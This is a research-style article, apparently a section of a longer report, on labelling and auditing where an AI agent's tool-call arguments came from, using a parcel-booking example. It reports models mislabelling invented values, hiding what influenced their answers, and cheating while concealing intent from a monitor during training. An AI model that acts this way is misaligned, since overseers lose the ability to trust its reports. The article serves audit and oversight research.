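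Conflicting information was also harder. When the prompt contained two pieces of information that supported different answers, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.64 to 0.75. But when the influential piece was another AI's answer, the trained Qwen models credited it only 8% to 9% of the time. An agent that receives work from other agents might also fail to credit that work.

The trained Qwen3-8B made 339 errors in 2,121 scored responses. In 197 of them it left out something that had influenced its answer, and in 142 it credited information that hadn't mattered. Annotators examined 50 errors of each type. In 48 of the 50 false credits, the model would have given the same answer without the credited information. In 32 of the 50 omissions, it presented an answer it had adopted as its own knowledge. For example, it normally named Bobby Ewing as Patrick Duffy's character in *Dallas*, but switched to J.R.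 Ewing when a user suggested it and wrote "RELIED ON: none".

All the trained models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the main tests used questions with one short answer. Zhou and colleagues warn that someone could use the same labels to teach a model to hide influences, by training it on the opposite statements.

### A proposal for tool arguments

The removal test could be adapted to `ship_parcel`, though nobody seems to have tested this. The proposal below uses the argument `service` and a simulated courier, so no parcels are sent.

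1. Add a field called `service_depends_on` to the schema and run the lamp request. Suppose the model chooses "express" and writes "none" in the new field.
2. Run the unchanged request four more times. Continue only if the model chooses "express" at least three times, because otherwise the choice is too unstable to test.
3. Delete "so it arrives by Friday" from the user's message and run the request four times. If "express" appears at most once, the deadline influenced the choice. If it appears three or four times, the deadline didn't. If it appears twice, discard the result.
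4. Restore the deadline and repeat the test for the contacts lookup, the developer's instructions and the schema's default, changing or removing one at a time.
5. In the saved call, replace "none" with the measured influence, such as "the deadline in the user's message". Leave "express" and the other arguments unchanged.
6. Train the model on many such calls, covering different tools and kinds of information, and test it on tools it hasn't seen.

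CREDIT has no counterpart to the second step because each of its suggestions points to one known answer. Tool arguments may not have one. An invented phone number may differ on every run, so it would change whichever phrase was deleted, and every phrase would appear influential. The repeat runs would reveal this. If the number keeps changing and a search finds no source for it, the right target for its field is "none".

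Testing four pieces of information takes 20 extra runs per request, but each run covers all six arguments. The developer does these extra runs only during training.

An origin label records where a value came from, not what influenced the model to write it. If the user asked for express delivery, that value is `stated` even if the removal test finds that the request had no influence. A required phone field may lead the model to write a number, but the field isn't the source of that number. Influence should therefore be recorded in a separate field. A developer could train the model to label origins using matching results and the harness's records, where these are reliable, and use the removal test to check the reasons given for inferred values.

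People reading transcripts may not provide better training labels. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), a study of answers that models write from supplied passages, three annotators judged 120 answers. Each agreed with the study's automatic labels in 77% to 82% of cases, and pairs of annotators agreed in 75% to 81%. The annotators tended to blame the model for a plainly false answer even when it had faithfully copied the passage.

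### Confessions and trained source statements

A model can also report on its work after finishing it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes how Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in 2025 to write a confession after the main answer, and rewarded the confession's honesty separately from success at the task. The confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour. An agent's confession after the courier booking could list the values that the user never gave.

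In Self-Report Fine-Tuning, researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models also became more willing to admit hidden goals. *Split Personality Training* trains honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model does the task, so this training can't alter how the model performs it. That would be an advantage for a developer who wants labels from an agent that already works well.

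Confessions can be false, however. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was asked about four traits it had not been trained to have, including making up citations, and admitted to each in 17.5% to 20% of the questions about it. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports that confession rates varied greatly with the question's wording, and that a control model gave a specific, alarming confession that matched nothing in its training. A test of confessions about tool calls would therefore need to count values the user stated that the model reported as invented, as well as inventions it failed to report.

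Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, trained a model to give a source for every sentence of its answer. Their agents answer questions about images with the help of tools for tasks such as reading text or searching the web. For each sentence, the model names a tool call, quotes the evidence and says whether the sentence quotes, condenses or draws an inference from it. Software checks the format, and a judge checks that the call and the evidence exist and that the evidence supports the sentence. The reward is

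*R* = *A* × *T* × (*w*₀ + *w*₁*C*),

where *A* is 1 for a correct answer and *T* is 1 if every source statement passes. Otherwise, each is 0. *C* is the share of tool calls that the answer validly cites, and the two weights set how much that share counts. A correct answer with one fabricated source therefore earns nothing.

After the model had learned from examples, 77.5% of its source statements passed the traceability test. Reinforcement learning with this reward raised the figure to 93.6%, and accuracy on the questions rose from 73.6% to 78.2%. When Yu and colleagues left out the factor *T*, traceability was still 91.7%, but agreement with the reference sources, on a measure that combines precision and recall, fell from 90.5% to 82.8%. They point out that a valid source doesn't prove the model used it.

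TRACER's method would need changes before it could label tool arguments. It requires every sentence to cite at least one tool call, so the model can't mark a statement as coming from the user or as having no source. A model trained under the same rule to label the arguments of `ship_parcel` would have to cite a tool call for the invented phone number.

SAP's practice conversations could supply much of the data for a direct test, because the software that generates them records where each value came from. A researcher could have a model fill in the arguments and label the source of each one, then compare its labels with the records. The test would also need cases with a missing value and no one to ask, because otherwise the model would have few invented values to label.

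### Honest reporting can vary between training runs

Even if one training run produces a model that reports honestly, another run of the same procedure may not. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20 times with the same procedure. The task was to reach a target number by combining four given numbers. The model had already learned to admit when it failed, and the training then rewarded only correct solutions. By the end, the share of problems solved ranged from 34.0% to 49.0% across the 20 versions, while the share of failures admitted ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%.

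Very small differences were enough to cause this. In one experiment, the researchers saved the model halfway through training and continued ten times from the same point, changing only the random choices in its later outputs. The ten resulting versions reported between 11% and 88% of their failures. That was the widest spread in eight such experiments, and most were much narrower. Two other model families, Gemma and Phi, didn't show such large variation in smaller tests.

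A behaviour that training leaves unspecified seems especially likely to drift. Feng and colleagues taught the model the phrase "Thanks for the question" without any rule for when to use it, and after further training its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the phrase should appear, 19 of 20 versions still followed the rule perfectly at the end. A required label field might keep its format reliably for the same reason. But whether the label is true depends on the facts of each call, which makes labelling correctly much harder to learn than responding to a marker.

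Feng and colleagues' remedy is to penalise the model for drifting from its starting behaviour, but only in well-formed responses that fail the task. This cut the standard deviation of the admission rate from 18.9 to 8.9 percentage points in the main experiment, and from 28 to 9 points with a 7-billion-parameter model. The effect on the share of problems solved varied with the model and the task. The share fell by about 6 points in the main experiment and by about 8 on a second task, but rose by about 7 with the 7-billion-parameter model.

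The penalty only preserves a habit that the model already has. A developer could instead reward honest reports directly, but Feng and colleagues found that this can't bring back a behaviour that has disappeared from the model's outputs altogether. In either case, the developer should measure the accuracy of labels again after every training run, because reporting can change a lot while the success rate on tasks stays stable.

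### When an honest label costs the model its reward

Penalizing filled-in values can teach a model to mislabel them. Suppose a developer withholds the reward from any call with an argument labelled `invented`. A model that made up a phone number then gets no reward if it labels the number `invented`, but gets the full reward if it labels it `stated` and nobody checks. Training will favour the false label, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive.

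Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, analyses this problem with a mathematical model of reinforcement learning. A task pays 1, and a monitor withholds the payment when it detects cheating. It detects open cheating with probability *d*ₒ and concealed cheating with the lower probability *d*ₖ. If concealment costs *c*, it pays better than open cheating when

*d*ₒ − *d*ₖ > *c*.

In the lamp example, an honest label guarantees that the invention is detected, so *d*ₒ is 1. If checks catch 60% of false labels and lying itself lowers the reward by almost nothing, a false label earns 0.4 on average and an honest one earns 0. If the model could also give up for a reward of 0, the checks would have to catch nearly every false label to remove the incentive to lie.

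Rewarding the model for asking the user can change this. If a question about a missing value earns 0.5, the model gets more reward for asking than for giving a false label. The developer also has to check some of the questions and give no reward for needless ones, or the model could earn the reward by asking for a number that is already in the contacts. Alternatively, the simulated courier could reject every phone number without a valid source, so that an invented number would never earn anything.

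Hochberg's analysis is theoretical, but it cites an experiment in which a second model monitored a reasoning model and triggered a penalty whenever it caught cheating. After prolonged training, the reasoning model still cheated but no longer revealed its intention. According to Hochberg, OpenAI tries to avoid this effect by leaving rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training sample. Confessions similarly avoid it by keeping the honesty reward separate from the task reward. A developer who trains labels should also separate these rewards and make sure that a truthful `invented` label never receives a lower reward than a false `stated` label.

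### What a checkable source adds

If the model has to point to a source and code checks the pointer, as in DREAMS, the check would catch nearly every false `stated` or `tool_return` label during training.

Training would then push the model toward labels that code can't check. The model could label the phone number `inferred` and say that it used Dana's area code. It could also save effort by labeling every value `inferred`, even those with a good source.

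Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a similar choice. Their models had to say whether a program was correct. The answer "correct" always earned *b* because the reward didn't check it. The answer "buggy" earned *r*, but only if the model supplied an input that made the program fail, which it managed with probability *p*. As a first approximation, honest answers about buggy programs survive training if

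*pr* / *b* > 1.

No run above this threshold ended with the model nearly always bluffing. This held for two code models, logic puzzles and a mathematics test in which "I don't know" was the unchecked answer. Most runs below the threshold did end in bluffing, but a few just under it recovered because the models got better at supplying valid evidence.

For labels, *r* would be the reward for a pointer that passes the check and *b* the reward for an unchecked `inferred`. Suppose the model finds the right pointer 70% of the time and *r* is 1. If *b* is also 1, the ratio is 0.7 and the model will tend to label everything `inferred`. If *b* is 0.5, the ratio is 1.4 and the model should keep looking for sources. But if the developer sets *b* too low, the model might start attaching pointers to values it had inferred, much as both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy when the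 ratio reached 3.

A pointer can pass the check and still be wrong. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, has a category called "wrong source" for numbers that exist but belong to a different experiment or measurement. The model would make a similar error if it entered the courier's helpline number as Dana's. Training could make this more common, because a model that gets no reward for a made-up number may learn to copy any phone number it can find. The check should therefore confirm both that the number appears in the cited place and that it belongs to Dana.

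Some checks should stay out of training so that the model can't learn to satisfy them. Hochberg proposes comparing the monitor used in training with an independent one. For tool calls, people could trace a sample of values back to their sources, or a developer could rerun some requests with the cited passage removed. If the training check finds fewer false labels over time while the independent check finds as many as before, the model has probably learned to evade the training check.

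## How an auditor would use the records

An auditor can use origin records to explain one harmful action, to estimate how often an agent acts on values the user never gave, or to test whether the labels are correct. Explaining an action requires one record and its sources. Estimating rates and testing labels require a random sample of calls, because the calls that lead to complaints aren't typical.

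### Tracing a complaint

In the lamp example, suppose again that the courier couldn't find Dana's house, called 555-0134 and reached a stranger, and that the lamp eventually arrived broken. The user wants compensation from the company behind the assistant. The company replies that the user chose to send the lamp without insurance.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends settling four things before opening any record: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records needed and who wrote each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict can be "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". Suppose the company's policy treats a value as the user's choice only if the user stated it or confirmed it on a screen. The auditor can then work back from the disputed value, the insured value of 0:

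1. Ask the courier what value it received. If its booking shows 0, the log is right about the value. If it shows something else, the error happened after the call.
2. Open the source. The record labels the 0 `default` and points to version 3.2 of the schema, which does contain that default.
3. Look for evidence that the user chose it anyway. The user's message doesn't mention insurance, and the list of approvals is empty.
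4. Ask whether the value contributed to the harm. The lack of insurance didn't break the lamp, but it left the user without compensation.
5. List who could have prevented the error, and how.

These records contradict the company's claim. The same steps for the phone number lead to the label `invented` and an empty list of sources.

| Party | Insured value of 0 | Phone number 555-0134 |
|---|---|---|
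| User | Could have asked for insurance, but never saw the value | Could have given the number, but nobody asked for it |
| Model developer | Could have trained the model to raise insurance for fragile goods | Could have trained the model to ask for missing numbers |
| Tool author | Could have chosen a different default | Could have made the number optional |
| Deploying company | Could have shown the value before booking | Could have stopped the call |

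The deploying company had the last chance to stop the invented phone number from reaching the courier. Its harness writes the record just before the call, so it had already labelled the number `invented` when it let the call through. Responsibility for the insured value is split more evenly between the tool author, who chose the default, and the company, which didn't show it to the user.

An auditor's report should make clear whether it identifies a step that could have prevented an error or one that caused it, and what "caused" means. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, compared a rule that finds the point where the outcome became inevitable with one that finds the step that made the most difference. The two rules picked different steps in 52 of 60 simulated runs in which one step looked something up and a later step used the result in a tool call.

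An auditor can't tell from the records what the user meant, such as whether they would have paid for insurance if asked, or whether arriving by Friday was worth the price of express delivery. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives a made-up example in which a firm claims that a person properly authorised every email of a certain kind. The chat interface logged a user's confirmation of one of these emails, but the server that issues permissions has no matching entry. The missing entry contradicts the firm's claim, but it doesn't show that the user didn't want to send the email, or who is legally responsible.

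Missing records can also keep an auditor from deciding. In the same example, the server's log for one hour is lost, so nobody can tell whether another email was permitted. The auditor marks that email "undecidable" and names the missing log. If the courier assistant kept notes between sessions and the company had deleted them, the auditor couldn't rule out that the user had once asked never to insure parcels.

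### Drawing a sample

A company that wants to know how often its labels are false could use this procedure:

1. Get the list of calls from someone outside the harness, such as the courier. Report any booking that has no log entry as a missing record.
2. Sort the arguments by how much damage a wrong value could do, and then by label.
3. Draw arguments at random from each group, taking at most one from any conversation.
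4. Give two reviewers the value, the schema and everything in the model's context, but not the original label, source or reason. Each reviewer labels the value without seeing the other's answer.
5. Have a third person settle disagreements by opening the sources.
6. Compare the results with the original labels and calculate an error rate for each group.

Taking one argument per conversation matters because errors tend to occur together in the same conversation. For example, one summary passed on as a user message can give every value in it a false `stated` label. If reviewers took four labels from each of 100 conversations, and the correlation between errors in the same conversation was 0.3, the 400 labels would give about as much information as 210 independent ones.

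Reviewers make mistakes too. For *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) labelled which information an agent could properly use for a given tool or argument. Three outside annotators relabelled a sample from each of the study's datasets without seeing the original labels or each other's. All three agreed on 67.1% of 2,400 labels, and their consensus matched the original in 78.9%. Liao and colleagues treat the 78.9% as a measure of agreement, not accuracy, since either side could be wrong. An auditor should likewise count a label as false only after someone has opened the source.

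### Working out the error rate

Suppose the reviewers check 400 `stated` labels and find that 12 are false. The estimated error rate *p* is 12/400, or 3%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the margin of error for a sample of size *n* is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97/400) ≈ 0.017,

or 1.7 percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 1.3% and 4.7%. Reducing the margin to half a point would take about 4,500 labels. The margin covers only the luck of the draw. If the reviewers wrongly rejected 1% of the true labels, about four of the 12 errors would be their own.

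Some labels may be false even if an auditor finds no errors in a sample. If 1% of the labels were false, a random sample of 300 would contain no false ones about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. In general, if a random sample of *n* labels has no errors, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 labels without an error.

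To estimate the overall rate, the auditor has to weight each group by its size. Suppose an assistant that books couriers and pays bills produces 100,000 `stated` labels in a month.

| Arguments | `stated` labels in the month | Sample | False | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments and addresses | 20,000 | 400 | 12 | 3% |
| Dates and other identifiers | 30,000 | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Other settings | 50,000 | 100 | 1 | 1% |

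The overall rate is 0.2 × 3% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.5 × 1% = 1.7%. Dividing the 17 errors by the 700 labels would give 2.4%, which is too high because payments and addresses make up a larger share of the sample than of the month's calls.

An auditor should take the largest sample from payments and addresses, because a false `stated` label can do the most harm there. The harness is likely to let a value through without asking the user to confirm it if it seems to come from the user, and after a mistake the company may tell the user that they supplied the account themselves.

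A low rate of false labels can still be expensive. If 1% of the 20,000 labels on payments and addresses were false, 200 values would have the wrong label. If one in ten of those values was also wrong, and each sent $1,700 to the wrong account, the loss would be $34,000. The same number of mistakes about a $6 delivery upgrade would cost $120. A sample of 300 with no false labels couldn't rule out either case.

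### Counting filled-in values

The sample can also correct an estimate of how often the agent acts on filled-in values. Simply counting labels gives the wrong answer if some labels are false. Let *F* be the number of arguments labelled as filled in and *S* the number labelled as stated. If a share *a* of the first group was really stated, and a share *b* of the second was really filled in, the corrected number of filled-in values is

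*F*(1 − *a*) + *Sb*.

Suppose the labels show 400 filled-in values and 600 stated ones, with *a* at 2% and *b* at 3%. The corrected number of filled-in values is 392 + 18 = 410, only 10 more than the labels show. The effect on a rare label can be much larger. If only 20 values were labeled `invented`, and half of the 18 values wrongly labeled `stated` were also invented, the true number of invented values would be 29.

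The count of filled-in values should include only calls that ran, and it should separate lookups from actions such as bookings and payments. It should also break the values down by label, because an assistant that often copies sensible defaults may have a higher total than one that occasionally invents account numbers, yet be much safer.

### Changing only the source

Logs show what an agent did with the information it had, but not what it would have done if an unreliable source had contradicted that information. Liao and colleagues test this in the main part of their study by changing only how the prompt describes a statement's source.

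The researchers used 450 tasks, each with eight pieces of information, such as a user's request, a lookup result or an old note. For each task, they checked the agent's choice of tool and two argument values. The prompt included a policy that current requests, current records and explicit rules could determine an action, but outside notes and outdated records could not. The researchers then added one statement, keeping its wording and position the same while marking its source as either trusted and current or untrusted and external. In one task, the right action was to exchange an item, but the added statement called for cancelling the order.

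Changing the mark altered the tool or argument in 5.4% of pairs when the statement contradicted the right answer, and in 1.7% when the statement supported it. The table shows the results for contradicting statements. "Wrong" means different from the task's reference answer, regardless of the statement's source.

| Model | Wrong with no added statement | Wrong, source marked trusted | Wrong, source marked untrusted | Choice changed with the mark |
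|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.6% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 1.0% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.0% | 6.3% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1% | 14.7% | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 20.5% | 31.7% | 28.1% | 15.0% |
| All five | 6.7% | 12.2% | 9.5% | 5.4% |

A change in the agent's choice can be an improvement. Marking a contradicting statement as untrusted corrected a wrong choice in 4.0% of pairs and made a right choice wrong in 1.2%. A low rate of change doesn't mean the choices are right. Qwen3-30B rarely changed its choice because it treated the two sources almost alike, but it made about three times as many errors with either version of the statement as without it. Llama-3.3-70B changed its choice more often because it ignored many of the statements marked as untrusted.

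Liao and colleagues also removed information to see whether good evidence was hiding the effect of bad evidence. In one task, the user had authorised two bags for a flight, but an outdated preference was for four. Qwen3-4B correctly chose two. When they removed the user's authorisation, it chose four, and when they also removed the old preference, it chose two again. This pattern of right, wrong and right again appeared in 2.4% of comparisons. A log of the original run would have shown a correct value with a good source, and no sign that the old preference could affect the result.

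An auditor could run a similar test on the lamp call by adding the statement "Dana's address is now B-2210", marked as a current contacts entry in one run and as an outside note in another. If the assistant switches to B-2210 in both runs, anyone who can show it a note may be able to redirect a parcel. The auditor couldn't learn this from past records that correctly trace A-4471 to the contacts.

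The test can also measure whether a safeguard works. In cases with an untrusted contradicting statement, the models were wrong 14.9% of the time without the policy on sources and 9.5% of the time with it. Most of the improvement came from Mistral and Llama, and DeepSeek did slightly worse with the policy.

These rates come from tasks that deliberately mixed good and bad information, so they don't show how often ordinary agents go wrong. The models tested are also much weaker than today's leading ones, and the researchers wrote the source into the text instead of delivering it through a real lookup or memory. An auditor should repeat the test with the agent's own tools and model.

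### What laws and standards require

None of the rules and standards below is known to require recording where each argument came from, but some require logs or proof of approval, which supply part of the evidence.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging of events. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. It applies from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products. The law firm Cooley reports that these dates were set by an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026. An assistant that only books couriers would normally fall outside both groups.

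The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act mostly leaves their contents to the provider. It sets minimum contents, such as the time of each use and the database searched, only for remote biometric identification. Mahale points out that companies have to keep logs for at least six months, compared with ten years for technical documentation. A company that deletes its logs after six months could lose the sources behind a label before a late complaint arrives.

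People affected by certain high-risk decisions have had a right to an explanation since 2 August 2026, 16 months before the first logging duties begin. In Mahale's reading, the explanation has to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not how the system produced its output.

The Act's rules on human oversight may support origin labels better than its rules on logging do. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can satisfy the recording duty without showing that effective oversight was possible. For example, someone who can't tell whether the user gave an account number or the model invented it is poorly placed to oversee payments.

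Two standards on AI logging are nearly finished. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* describes the international one as setting out common requirements and an information model for logging events. The European one, EN 18229-1, is meant to support the AI Act. Its topics, as listed by the German engineering association VDE, include risk management, monitoring and instructions for use. The list doesn't mention where argument values come from, but the final text might. The formal request for the European standard gives little guidance. Mahale found that it only requires the drafters to cover the elements of Article 12.

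*Agentic process evidence* quotes a requirement from OWASP, a software security organisation, that logs of security-critical actions include the approver, the time, the action's arguments and the outcome. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* notes that the minimum fields in a draft on agent identity from the IETF, which develops internet standards, include the requested action but not arguments such as the recipient.

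US credit rules come closest to requiring a record of where each value came from, but they concern the reasons for a decision and don't require a label on every argument. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) concludes that when an agent is involved in a credit decision, the audit trail must make it possible to reconstruct the main reasons in a form that can be given to the consumer. If an agent entered an invented income into a scoring tool and the applicant was turned down for low income, the lender would need to know that the income was invented to explain the decision honestly.

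### Proof of approval in payments

The main question in payment law is whether the customer authorised a payment. Under Article 72 of the EU's 2015 directive on payment services, which still applies, a record that someone used the customer's card or account isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment.

A new Payment Services Regulation will replace many of the current rules. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October 2026. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, or 27 months for checks that the payee's name matches the account. Most of it will therefore apply in the second half of 2028 at the earliest. *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, by the consultancy Sopra Steria, explains that a successful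 security check will no longer count as proof that the customer was negligent.

Some payment protocols for agents produce stronger evidence of approval. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses mandates, which are digitally signed permissions for a purchase and its payment. If the user is present, they see the final purchase on a trusted screen and sign it. If not, they sign a set of limits in advance, and the agent signs the final purchase within those limits. The trusted screen must run on ordinary code, so a language model can't use it to approve a purchase for the user.

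In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together can show what the user and each company saw. According to UCP, a related commerce protocol, someone may need to verify them months later. But the agent fills in the mandates after working out what the user wants, and AP2's specification doesn't cover that step. In the egg order, a signed mandate could have proved that Smith approved four cartons, but it would not have shown why the agent chose four.

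The agent can fill in even more values when the user sets limits in advance. If the user had authorised any delivery service under $20, the agent could have chosen express without asking the user to sign again. The mandate would show only that the choice was within the limits, so the value would still be `inferred`. One of AP2's principles is "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action", but its signatures verify what the user approved and can't show which details the agent inferred.

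### Records written by the company under audit

The company under audit usually controls the software that writes the origin records, and this is the most serious objection to relying on them. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Records can also be incomplete without anyone tampering with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, omitted refused replies containing tool calls from its records in 19 of 28 runs.

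Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues gave models and people 115 records with one deliberate change each, along with the unchanged originals. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. A panel of people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. The models also overestimated the share of their evidence that came from something other than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

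A second record, kept outside the harness, worked much better. Dai and colleagues logged the agent's actions and what passed between the harness and the model, then used software to compare this log with the harness's record. In one test, the software detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. For tool calls, such a log would contain the messages and tool returns the model received, so an auditor could search it for the source of each value. An auditor could check `stated` labels more simply by comparing them with the user's own copy of the conversation.

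A company may not be able to set up a second, independent log for every call. Without one, it can still use its records to find faults, but it shouldn't present them as proof that there are none. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* shows that one well-documented exception can disprove the claim that users approved every payment, while supporting that claim takes evidence that no payment is missing from the records.

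### Labels that blame users

A company could use a `stated` label to blame the user for a mistake. Suppose the user had typed "41 Elm Street", while Dana's contacts entry listed the number as 14. The label would be correct, but the assistant would have had both addresses and could have asked which was right. The label shows only who supplied the value, so an auditor judging fault has to list everyone who could have prevented the error.

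Approvals need similar care, because clicking "Confirm" doesn't prove that the user read every value. Similarly, the EU's new payment rules don't treat a successful security check as proof of negligence.

Companies can reduce the risk of unfairly blaming users by showing them the record and letting them dispute it. They should also treat a `stated` label as unsupported if it doesn't point to the user's exact words. If the company has lost those words, it seems fairer to give the user the benefit of the doubt, since the user had no control over the log. With these rules, the labels can also protect users. In the lamp complaint, the label `default` disproved the company's claim that the user had chosen to go without insurance.

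### Reviewers who trust the label

Reviewers in a hurry may approve any value with a reassuring label. The models in Jiao and colleagues' tests made a similar mistake, accepting nearly every weak claim that carried a wrong label. Hiding the label prevents this in an audit, but a reviewer who approves live calls needs some information about where each value came from. The screen could show the user's words or the contacts entry beside each value and reveal the label only after the reviewer has decided.

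The company can test its reviewers by planting false labels among the real ones. If the reviewers find 60% of the planted errors and 12 real errors in a sample of 400, the sample probably contains closer to 20 real errors, which would raise the estimated error rate from 3% to 5%. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Dai and colleagues had to revise their method of altering records five times before a strong model could no longer tell altered records from originals.
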